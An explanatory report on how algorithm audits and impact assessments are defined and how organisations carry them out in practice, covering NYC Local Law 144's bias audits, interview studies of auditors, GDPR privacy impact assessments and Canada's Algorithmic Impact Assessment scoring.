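# Algorithm audits and impact assessments: the ideals and what organisations do

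## What algorithm audits and impact assessments are meant to do

An algorithm audit assesses an automated system against stated expectations and is meant to hold someone to account for the result. The system might rank job applicants, recommend videos or flag families for a child protection visit. An impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom a system may harm and how the harm will be reduced. The organisation usually writes it itself before using the system. Some laws now require audits or impact assessments. Companies also commission audits from outside firms or have their own staff do them, and academics and journalists audit systems on their own initiative.

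### What makes an assessment an audit

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its explicit or implied aim. "Independent" means that the people assessing the system work separately from the team that engineered it, though both may belong to the same company. The target must be specific and is ideally a system in real use, but an open-source substitute is sometimes enough. One audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio, for example, examined OpenCV, the open-source vision software it runs on. The expectations can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. The result must inform a judgement that has consequences for somebody. Birhane and colleagues therefore left out of their survey many academic papers that studied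 fairness or safety in the abstract, because nobody would be held accountable for the findings.

Other definitions differ on whether an audit needs written criteria. The literature review *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) counts any "empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". This requires no written criteria and largely excludes a company's private checks before launch. A software standard from the engineering body IEEE, quoted in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), describes an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards, plans and the like, so it requires a document to check against.

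Ordinary testing checks whether a system works. Raji and colleagues borrow a comparison from environmental studies, where a power plant can produce electricity without interruption and still poison the river. In the same way, a hiring tool can pass every engineering check and still turn away qualified women. An audit may use the same tests, but it also needs a reason for running them and an aim, a point that *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) takes from Birhane and colleagues. Certification is a formal declaration that a product or organisation meets a standard. It often relies on an audit, but an audit can end with a bad result or no verdict. Consulting is advice to a client, who is free to ignore it. The same firm may sell both audits and advice, so the name on the contract does little to show which one the client is getting.

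Impact assessments originated separately from audits, in the planning of new developments, programmes and policies. In a social impact assessment, as Raji and colleagues describe it, assessors identify how a system might change people's health, rights, property, communities or political life, and judge how severe each harm would be in the setting where the system will operate. For a tool that scores reports of child abuse, assessors would ask, before any agency bought it, what happens to a family that the tool wrongly flags. After a year of use, auditors could count how often the tool had wrongly flagged families, and which ones. The two practices overlap, since auditors can also examine a system before its release, and some audit procedures include an impact assessment as one of their documents.

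### Who carries out an audit

In a first-party audit, the organisation's own staff do the work. For example, a software company's audit team might review a product that another team is about to ship. In a second-party audit, the organisation hires a contractor, as when a maker of recruitment software pays a firm for the yearly bias audit that New York City requires. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an outsider who has no contract with the organisation. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), probably the best-known example, tested commercial face-analysis systems and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

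An auditor's access depends partly on whether they work for the company being audited. Employees can read design documents and inspect training data. Outsiders often have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the system's internals or records. Outsiders can choose their own questions, but Birhane and colleagues warn that they also risk retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

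The terms for auditors are used inconsistently, mostly when the auditor is a hired firm. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. Raji and colleagues use "internal" only for employees. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written mostly by people at the auditing firm BABL AI, describes its scheme for professional engagements as an "external" audit. Some laws and companies use "third-party" for the same arrangement. It is therefore safer to check who employs or pays the auditor than to rely on the label.

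### Six ideals and where they come from

Much of the thinking about what a good audit looks like comes from accounting. A company's managers draw up its accounts, and the shareholders cannot go through the books themselves. An accountant from outside the management therefore examines the accounts against published standards and gives the shareholders an opinion. Raji and colleagues say financial audits arose because regulators and shareholders feared that managers of large firms would squander the profits. The audit gives shareholders assurance, which is a stated degree of confidence, given to people outside the auditee (the organisation under audit), that a claim is true. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* applies this to AI with what it calls a "criterion audit", which is meant to assure outsiders that an organisation can govern its algorithms in ways that limit harm.

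Six ideals follow from this model and from the definitions above.

- *Independence* - The auditee does not control the auditor's appointment, pay, scope, access or publication. This asks for more than Birhane and colleagues' definition does, since they require only separation from the engineers.
- *Stated criteria* - The auditor says which rules or thresholds the system has to meet. Accountants have accounting standards. For AI, Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 to start from companies' own published principles, for want of anything firmer, while admitting that critics found such principles vague.
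- *Adequate evidence* - The auditor sees enough to support the conclusion. Internal auditors in finance typically have free access to records and people across the organisation, and their professional standards tell them to gather sufficient information.
- *Competence* - The auditor knows how to do the work. Birhane and colleagues would have auditors who carry out legal mandates hold a certificate or other qualification, and answer to some outside body for the quality of their work.
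- *Publication* - The result reaches regulators and the public, including the people whom the system affects. For a first-party audit, which reports mainly to management, this is the hardest ideal to meet.
- *Consequences* - Somebody acts on the result. The company may redesign or recall the product, or a regulator may restrict or ban its use.

Impact assessments are meant to meet the same standards, but they have to achieve independence differently because the organisation is writing about its own plans. Raji and colleagues suggest an ethics review board that includes independent experts in the field and members of marginalised groups, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions.

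### An audit from the inside: the framework of Raji and colleagues

Raji and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google at the time, turned these borrowed ideas into a procedure for first-party audits before launch. Besides finance, they drew on aerospace and medical devices, two industries that document every step of a design. They illustrated the procedure with an imaginary consultancy hired to build a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile and, for another client, a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

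The work begins with *scoping*. The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it has to respect, and they write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly examine the system itself at this stage. During *mapping*, they record who built which part, interview the engineers and start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method for listing and ranking foreseeable failures. For the screening tool, these failures include false alarms that may separate families and missed cases that may leave children injured or dead. The smile detector seems less dangerous, but it may shut out autistic people or people from cultures where one does not smile for a portrait.

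In *artifact collection* the auditors gather documents, including model cards, which describe how a model performs for different groups, and datasheets, which describe where the data came from. If documents are missing, the auditors may have the product team write them. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that nearly 78 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger, which suggests the booth might work less well for older customers. The auditors begin *testing* only after this stage. They feed the system inputs designed to make it fail and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In *reflection* they compare the results with the expectations from the scoping stage and write their report. The photo booth might need more varied training data and a screen asking customers to agree to the automatic trigger. The consultancy might have to delay the screening tool, or might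 drop it.

After the audit, the auditors present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team, and a plan is made to fix the problems. A "design history file", an idea from the medical device industry, keeps the documents so that someone can later work out who decided what.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge two weak points. Internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, so the audit can become reputation management, and Raji and colleagues regard internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks. They also expect engineers to ask how close to equal a system's performance across groups has to be before it is acceptable. Safety engineers usually set a level of tolerable risk in advance. Raji and colleagues had no such figure for ethical harms, though they hoped the field might develop one.

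### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves the same question open. Researchers have studied it more closely than any other audit law, and the city's Public Advocate, in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), called it a first in the nation. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates, or employees up for promotion, when the employer relies heavily on its output. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as output that is the only factor, weighs more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement. The law therefore doesn't apply to an employer who treats the score as one of several equal considerations.

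New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer or employment agency to use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it will assess. A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

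Under the rule, an independent auditor cannot be anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule does not require a third-party audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that a vendor may arrange for an independent auditor to examine the vendor's own tool. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The auditor must use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, or test data if there are too few records for a statistically significant result, though the city has not set a standard for statistical significance. Auditors may not guess candidates' race or sex from other information.

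The calculation itself is short:

Selection rate = candidates in a group who advance ÷ candidates in that group who applied

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of picking them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

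Combining sex with race or ethnicity can reveal lower ratios than looking at each separately. In an example in the city's rule with 2,571 applicants, women have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial or ethnic group falls below 0.84, but Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789. There are only 17 women in this group, of whom seven advance, and one more success would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule also lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these 17 women do, provided the summary gives the reason and the group's numbers.

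A figure of 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The women's selection rate in the example above is exactly at this threshold; if 39 had advanced instead of 40, it would have been below it. A smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

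The federal guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were unconstitutional. They are still in effect, but the EEOC has put their repeal on its agenda, according to the National Law Review. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" on hiring, very likely these, had gone to the White House. On 8 December the commission also voted to end the yearly workforce report from which Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories, as NPR reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city's formula does not depend on the federal guidelines, but its reference to the report's categories may need to be revised.

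Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths threshold or set any other passing mark. The employer must make sure that an audit has taken place and publish the ratios, but the city's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results. An employer whose tool produced a ratio of 0.3 could publish that number and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination.

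## How a company audit runs from commission to report

Most of what researchers know about how company audits run comes from asking auditors. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024), one of the largest interview studies, draws on interviews with 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies and five audited their own systems. The interviews ran from April to August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and about a year before New York began enforcing Local Law 144, so some of the findings may be out of date.

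Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in and around algorithm auditing and interviewed ten leading people in the field for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). Only 56 of those surveyed had worked on an audit, and most of the figures below on what auditors do are based on 43 to 46 answers. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) follows a single audit at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca over 12 months. Mökander and Floridi disclose that AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate.

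Schiff and colleagues found that AI audits go through the same planning, performing and reporting stages as financial audits. These stages also match the framework of Raji and colleagues fairly well, but auditors rarely produced the same set of documents from one audit to the next.

### Why companies commission audits

Regulation was the most common motive, accounting for 104 of the 324 remarks about motives that Schiff and colleagues collected. Reputation accounted for 69. Much of this regulation did not exist yet. The interviewees mentioned the European Union's AI Act far more than any other law, and in 2022 it was still a draft. One American auditor doubted that companies would hurry to comply, since many had done little about the EU's data protection law years after it passed.

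Companies that worried about their reputation often called in auditors after a public outcry. An auditor in Singapore had seen clients start out afraid of regulators and the press, then realise they did not want to use poor models anyway. Some audits happened because one or two senior people believed in them. Pressure from investors and boards seemed to matter less.

Laws against discrimination can also discourage companies from commissioning voluntary audits. The auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed ranked clients' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees blamed the unwillingness on fear of legal liability. Liz O'Sullivan, head of the auditing firm Parity, said many legal teams think the company is safer if it doesn't know how much its models discriminate. An audit lead at a social media company said firms avoid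 looking at their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. Companies lose the choice to avoid an audit when the law requires one. Of all the survey's respondents, 89 per cent agreed that companies do nothing about ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure.

AstraZeneca's audit was voluntary. The company had published five ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020, including fairness, privacy and accountability, and wanted to know how far its business areas had adopted them. It also hoped to strengthen its brand and prepare for future legislation. Mökander and Floridi noticed that the audit was useful to managers before it started. It gave them a reason to discuss the principles with their teams, and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures they could show the auditors. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was taking up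 too much attention, and had to remind the team that the audit was not the point of the work.

### How client and auditor settle the scope

A governance audit examines how an organisation develops and supervises its AI systems, usually many at once. An algorithmic audit examines the data, performance and results of one system or a few. Of the 23 organisations in the interview study, ten did governance audits, five did algorithmic audits and four did both. The other four sold software for checking bias, privacy or explainability (how well people can understand a system's outputs).

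Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. A governance auditor might ask who approved the model and who would notice if it went wrong. An algorithmic auditor might compare approval rates for men and women. The bank could do well on one and badly on the other, so its choice of audit matters.

The client and auditor negotiate the scope, and often keep negotiating after work begins. According to Schiff and colleagues, audits took from a few weeks to more than a year, depending partly on the availability of data and the client's staff. Many outside auditors also sold advice and hoped for further work from the same client. Many interviewees said they might not be doing "true" auditing.

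People at AstraZeneca disagreed about what counted as AI. The company's internal audit department feared that a narrow definition would let risky systems escape attention. Some managers and statisticians didn't want extra paperwork for methods they had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects", one manager said, describing the work as large-scale analytics with standard statistics.

AstraZeneca avoided the problem of defining AI by listing examples instead. An automated test that helps decide which arm of a clinical trial a patient joins was in scope, but a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data was not. The company then rated the systems in scope as low, medium or high risk, based on the danger they posed to people and the company and how far they acted without human judgement.

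However, a company can't work out from a list of examples how many AI systems it has. AstraZeneca had no full inventory, so the auditors depended on the business to choose which projects they would examine in depth. Nothing in Mökander and Floridi's account suggests that anyone hid a bad project, but the auditors would have struggled to find out if someone had.

### Whom the auditors talk to

Auditors mostly talk to the people who build the systems, such as data scientists, machine learning engineers and heads of technology. In finance they also talk to risk managers, compliance staff and lawyers. They seldom talk to shareholders or the public. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors about involving the people affected, only two of the 46 who answered linked to any evidence that they had done so.

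Much of the work consists of getting departments to talk to each other. One American auditor told Schiff and colleagues that, for her, the success of a project had been forcing data scientists to explain themselves in language that the compliance team and managers could follow. Another described companies where three teams were working on the same issues without talking to each other.

Auditors also have to find out what the company knows about its own systems, which is often very little. Many clients had no list of their models and no record of where the data came from. Sometimes nobody could find the people who had decided on trade-offs, such as between accuracy and fairness. Without these records an auditor can't judge whether the training data were suitable, and without demographic data they can't compare groups. Raji and colleagues had allowed for the occasional missing document, but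 one auditor in Britain said in the interview study, "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits". The auditors in that study spent much of their time persuading clients to start keeping basic records.

The AstraZeneca auditors relied mainly on interviews and a sample of documents. They asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using a yes-or-no checklist. Mökander and Floridi thought the best moments came when the auditors and the company's experts discussed different ways to measure qualities like fairness. The interviews also revealed that departments understood "risk" differently. Research staff usually thought of patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts.

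This method worked less well for systems that AstraZeneca had bought or developed with partners. One employee who was asked about such a system's training data had tried and failed to get access to it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company's rules apply only to what it builds itself, its teams may outsource their most sensitive projects.

### What the auditors test

Most of the work that Schiff and colleagues' interviewees described was either risk management or model validation. In risk management, the auditor uses a questionnaire or scorecard to list ethical, legal, operational and reputational risks. One internal auditor in Spain had 14 questions that a product had to go through before launch, each tied to the company's five principles. Auditors put most of their effort into identifying risks, less into measuring them and least into reducing them. A bank might therefore learn that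 its loan model could disadvantage older applicants, but not how many it had turned down or what to do about the problem.

In model validation, the auditor checks a model's design, data or results. The most common tests were for unequal outcomes between groups, such as the impact ratio in Local Law 144. An internal auditor in Canada reviewed a model's whole history to check whether the developer had chosen the right approach and data and tested the model properly. More often, auditors checked only the outputs. They could be thorough only if the client was able and willing to share the model and its data. Clients tended to ask for the checks that regulation emphasised.

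Several auditors also built models themselves to improve performance or reduce bias. One American told Schiff and colleagues how good it felt to tell a client that removing 20 input variables and adjusting some settings had given the model far less disparate impact. The changes probably helped the people the model was judging, but an auditor who came back the next year would be assessing a model they had partly designed.

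The auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues showed a similar preference for what they can calculate. About 78 per cent of the 46 auditors checked the quality of the training data, and the same share checked accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness. About 74 per cent looked at real-world outcomes and 65 per cent at compliance with the law. Only about half examined how the company had engineered the system, or whether people could report harm and appeal against decisions. Fewer than 40 per cent assessed protection for whistleblowers.

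7 per cent used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38 per cent used none of the ready-made tools listed in the survey. Reid Blackman, head of the consultancy Virtue, gave one reason. Ready-made tools offer several mathematical definitions of fairness, and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once, so somebody has to decide which ones suit the case. This is a good argument for tailoring an audit, but it also means that two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same hiring tool.

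The auditors could not turn to regulators for an answer either. Schiff and colleagues' interviewees raised uncertainty about regulation more than any other difficulty, in 42 of 161 remarks about challenges. One said that when clients asked for an expert opinion on what to do, the answer was basically "I don't know, regulators don't know".

AstraZeneca's auditors ran no technical tests and did not review source code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some staff. "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" said one. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because the company needn't hand over trade secrets and because better procedures can improve systems it has not built yet. They accept that such an audit cannot verify an AI system's effects over time. Even without technical tests, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 working hours, roughly a year for one full-time employee. About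 four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting AI governance into practice.

Professional internal auditors expect more evidence than AstraZeneca's auditors gathered. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a procedure in which auditors identify the controls that a company relies on to manage a risk, then judge whether each control is well designed and works in practice. AstraZeneca's auditors also asked whether staff followed the company's procedures, but they relied on managers' accounts and sample documents. An interview can establish that a company has a rule about inclusive training data, but somebody has to look at the data to find out whether a particular model complies with it.

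### What is in the report and who reads it

Almost every audit in Schiff and colleagues' study ended with a technical report. Outside auditors usually designed their own templates, so the reports varied a lot. Data scientists might get results that fitted into a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code, charts and text, while managers might get a list of governance recommendations.

Nearly all the reports' readers worked for the client. In a few cases, auditors suspected that the client might adapt the report for a regulator. One auditor suggested editing the internal report for the company's website, or as a "sweetener for regulators". Schiff and colleagues conclude that many of these reports are really consulting documents. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several said that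 confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing anything.

A report for outsiders would need to explain more, because a customer reading an edited version on the website wouldn't know, as a manager inside the company might, that one team had refused to share its data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, recommends that a report give its scope, its conclusions and reasoning, and the level of assurance. It should also say what the auditors left out and why, for example because the company denied them access. Another auditor with the same access and the full report should be able to repeat most of the key steps.

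Many auditors had no specific way of telling whether an audit had succeeded, and some were intrigued that Schiff and colleagues had asked. A few pointed to less disparate impact, better accuracy or higher profits. Others were satisfied if they had delivered the promised report. An auditor in Spain said success begins when the client carries out the recommendations.

By that standard, many audits fall short. Four in five of the auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. The survey also asked what auditors needed and could not get:

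| What the auditor lacked | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before deployment | 53% |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% |
| Reports of harm after deployment | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| The ability to publish a report | 37% |
| The ability to write an internal report | 37% |
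| Contact with people who use or will use the system | 35% |
| The system's technical inputs | 35% |
| Contact with the people who built or deployed it | 23% |

The three most common complaints are about power, and complaints about information are less common. No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, compared with 58 per cent of second-party and 50 per cent of third-party auditors.

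Established internal audit practice includes a simple way to follow up on findings. The sample report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives each finding a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response and the name of the person responsible for it. In the example, a company's incident logs kept too little of users' conversations for anyone to investigate afterwards. The board and management both receive the findings, so the board can ask the person responsible whether they have fixed the problem.

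The AstraZeneca report was for the company's own decision-makers. A non-disclosure agreement prevents Mökander and Floridi from naming the firm that carried out the audit. They describe the difficulties of auditing in detail but did not try to measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved.

### What has changed since 2022

The best overview of later research is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. It covers responsible AI work in general, of which auditing is only a part. The review includes Schiff and colleagues' study, so it is not entirely independent confirmation of their findings.

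Companies seem to have become more organised. Earlier studies often describe individual enthusiasts who tested for bias on their own initiative. Since 2023 researchers have found more dedicated jobs, regular fairness testing and standard documentation, which some employers count towards performance targets. In studies before 2022, practitioners had often never heard of the open-source fairness toolkits, but many practitioners now use them and adapt them to their own work. The share of auditors who use no ready-made tools may therefore now be lower than the 38 per cent found earlier.

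The tools don't guarantee a good test. Deng and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. An audit report full of fairness statistics could have been produced in the same way.

Other problems have hardly changed. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners still complain that they have too little time for anything beyond a superficial check for bias, and that their tools focus on model outputs. Companies now involve users more often, but usually after finishing the main features.

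There is much less research on newer kinds of AI, since most of the studies in the review concern predictive models, such as those that score applicants. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports interviews with ten experts about evaluations of AI systems. The experts said that people still judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and previous work, and that pressure to release products quickly can conflict with the time an evaluation needs. They also said that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, so publishing a report may not be enough to reach the people who could act on it.

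Practitioners largely agree on what they would like an audit to include. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, asked 128 of them to rate 43 requirements for auditing robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. About 81 per cent of the ratings were favourable, and 41 of the requirements received strong support. But meeting a sensible requirement with a reluctant client and a small budget is much harder than approving of it in a survey, and nobody has yet tested how well this set works in real audits.

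*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studied audit reports on social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. It could analyse what the auditors said they had done, but could not verify that they had done it. The paper says that interviews with auditors would be a useful addition, but that the auditors' non-disclosure agreements might rule them out.

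## How organisations carry out impact assessments

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on how organisations carry out impact assessments comes from data protection. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to do a data protection impact assessment when their planned use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Software used to evaluate people usually needs data about them, so the rule covers many AI systems. Outside the EU, these assessments are more commonly called "privacy impact assessments".

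*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews, held between February and April 2025, with 26 data protection officers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals from 17 countries. Some had worked on two or three assessments and one on about a thousand. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and further introductions, and 19 of the 26 were based in Europe. The figures below show how many interviewees described a practice, so they are only a rough guide to how common it is.

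### The steps and who takes them

Organisations first have to decide whether a project needs an assessment at all. Half of the interviewees used a short screening test for this. An American consultant warned against broad yes-or-no questions, such as whether a project uses personal data, because a manager may say no and avoid the full assessment. Names or fingerprints are harder to overlook if the form lists them.

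The assessor then describes the system, including what data goes in, where it comes from and who sees the result. Some interviewees drew a diagram of how the data moves through the organisation. Next, the assessor works out who could be affected and what could go wrong, rates each risk and proposes ways to reduce it. For the council, one risk might be that families wait months for money because the software wrongly flagged their applications, and a deadline for checking flagged applications might reduce that risk. A data protection officer or manager approves the document, and other staff put the remedies in place. If a high risk remains, the GDPR requires the organisation to consult the regulator. Somebody should also review the assessment when the system changes.

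Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes* lists four steps that recur in organisations' assessments of AI systems: starting the assessment, gathering information about the model, weighing risks against benefits, and finding and testing ways to manage the risks. Organisations may take these steps in a different order or repeat them after launch.

The GDPR makes the organisation that decides how to use the data responsible for the assessment. Within the organisation, a project manager, the legal department, the security team or the data protection officer may do the work. The interviewees disagreed about whether the officer should write the assessment or only review it. One said that the business side is responsible but often knows too little, so the officer has to help or even take the lead. An American privacy engineer who had worked on more than 300 assessments said that one person from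 the business usually fills in the form and occasionally asks other teams for information.

Organisations seldom involve the people whose data they use in impact assessments. Eleven interviewees said they rarely or never did, while five did, for example through surveys or focus groups. Six consulted an employee council. Those who left people out mentioned cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no reason to include them.

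In a pilot in San José, California, companies were training software on street images to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. According to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the research institute was already working with the city's privacy office on an assessment process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

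### When assessments start and how long they stay current

Five interviewees described assessments as an afterthought. One of them said that by the time an assessment happens, things are "more difficult to change". If the council has already signed a contract for its software, an assessor can still suggest a clearer letter to applicants but will struggle to get a different system. Some companies have rules meant to prevent this. According to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires staff to assess every AI system and someone to review the assessment before development starts.

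A few interviewees repeated the assessment as a project developed. Nine said they built assessments into wider processes such as project management, but twelve treated them as a separate exercise. One adviser in the Netherlands thought keeping them separate could be useful, because a broader business review might reduce the assessment to one or two performance indicators.

Most interviewees who gave a timetable for reviews said once a year. Six said that organisations did not review assessments after finishing them. A Belgian consultant recommended a review every four or five months, but said clients tend to consider the job done and forget about it.

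### How assessors rate risks

Of the 22 interviewees who explained how they identify risks, half relied on brainstorming, discussion or their own experience. Seven started from harms people might suffer, and five from privacy goals or the principles in the GDPR. Fourteen of the 26 interviewees had developed their own method.

Rating the risks often involves a simple calculation. A lawyer in Kenya multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

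Risk score = likelihood × impact

In the council's case, a leak of every applicant's bank details might be very unlikely but disastrous, and score 1 × 5 = 5. A one-day delay for nearly everyone might score 5 × 1 = 5, but few people would treat the two risks alike. The assessor also has to choose the numbers, and one adviser who used this kind of scoring admitted that it was fairly subjective in practice. A harder problem, which the American consultant raised, is that a project's benefits and its harms to privacy often go to different people, so even an accurate score would not settle whether to go ahead.

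Twelve interviewees had no explicit criteria for judging whether a finished assessment was good enough. Others looked at whether it was complete, or whether it identified the risks and dealt with them. A template can make sure that somebody fills in every box but, as a researcher in Belgium pointed out, it can't guarantee that the answers are correct, and checking them takes expertise. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, introduced a common template in 2026. It may make assessments easier to compare, but it won't guarantee correct answers either.

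### Whether an assessment changes the design

Wairimu and colleagues planned to ask whether assessments had led to changes in the system, but they do not report how often this happened. Some of the people they interviewed had the power to stop a project. A head of privacy in Poland described blocking activities that were too risky, and a British adviser described stopping projects that turned out to be high risk as a whole.

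More often, the assessor makes recommendations and somebody else decides what to do. A consultant in France goes through the recommended measures with clients to find out what they already do, what they could realistically do and what they can't afford. One Brazilian organisation could let projects go ahead before the safeguards were ready by formally accepting the risk for a while. This may be sensible for a minor risk, but it means a completed assessment can describe protections that do not exist yet.

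Eleven interviewees talked about checking whether the safeguards were in place, and six of them followed up. Some of the others had little or no means of finding out, and some played no part in that stage. One Dutch adviser used the bargaining power of the institutions they represented to win the right to have independent auditors check, for instance, whether a supplier deleted data on time.

Half of the interviewees mentioned difficulty assessing risks or getting safeguards implemented, partly because the staff responsible put their main jobs first. Seven complained of weak enforcement, and several of them said regulators did not follow up on assessments.

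### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers more than privacy. An assessor looking at the council's software would also have to consider, for example, whether it discriminated against disabled applicants.

Of the 26 interviewees, only five had done an impact assessment, sixteen had not or were unfamiliar with them, and five did not say. Several wanted to extend their existing data protection assessments to save time and money, and some were still waiting for official guidance. One feared that yet another form would cause "assessment fatigue". Another welcomed the extra work because, in their experience, people in IT were reluctant to do the right thing unless they had to.

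The Belgian researcher pointed out that the organisation using a system has to write the assessment, but may have bought the system from a much more powerful company. The organisation could discover a serious risk and be unable to change the software, and a better form would not solve that problem. It could still decide not to use the system, which is perhaps the strongest argument for doing the assessment before buying.

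### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

Canada's federal government has required impact assessments for its automated decisions since 2019. The rule covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, according to the Government of Canada's guide to peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, describes a questionnaire in which departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about what they are doing to reduce it.

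| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw score. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Up to 25 per cent is level 1 (little or no impact), up to 50 per cent is level 2 (moderate), up to 75 per cent is level 3 (high) and anything above that is level 4 (very high).

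A single mitigation point can change whether a system needs an outside expert's review. Suppose a system has a raw score of 48, or 28 per cent of the maximum. If the department has 61 mitigation points, just under 80 per cent of those available, the system is at level 2 and needs the review. With 62 points, the department can deduct 15 per cent from the raw score, which lowers it to 40.8, or 24 per cent of the maximum. The system is then at level 1, which doesn't require the review.

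The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* place a tool used in employment insurance at level 1. The tool had a raw score of 30, which is about 18 per cent of the risk points on the current scale, and 29 mitigation points, which is too few for a deduction on that scale. Because the tool was at level 1, the department did not need a peer review, a public notice, or the analysis of effects on different groups that Canada calls Gender-based Analysis Plus.

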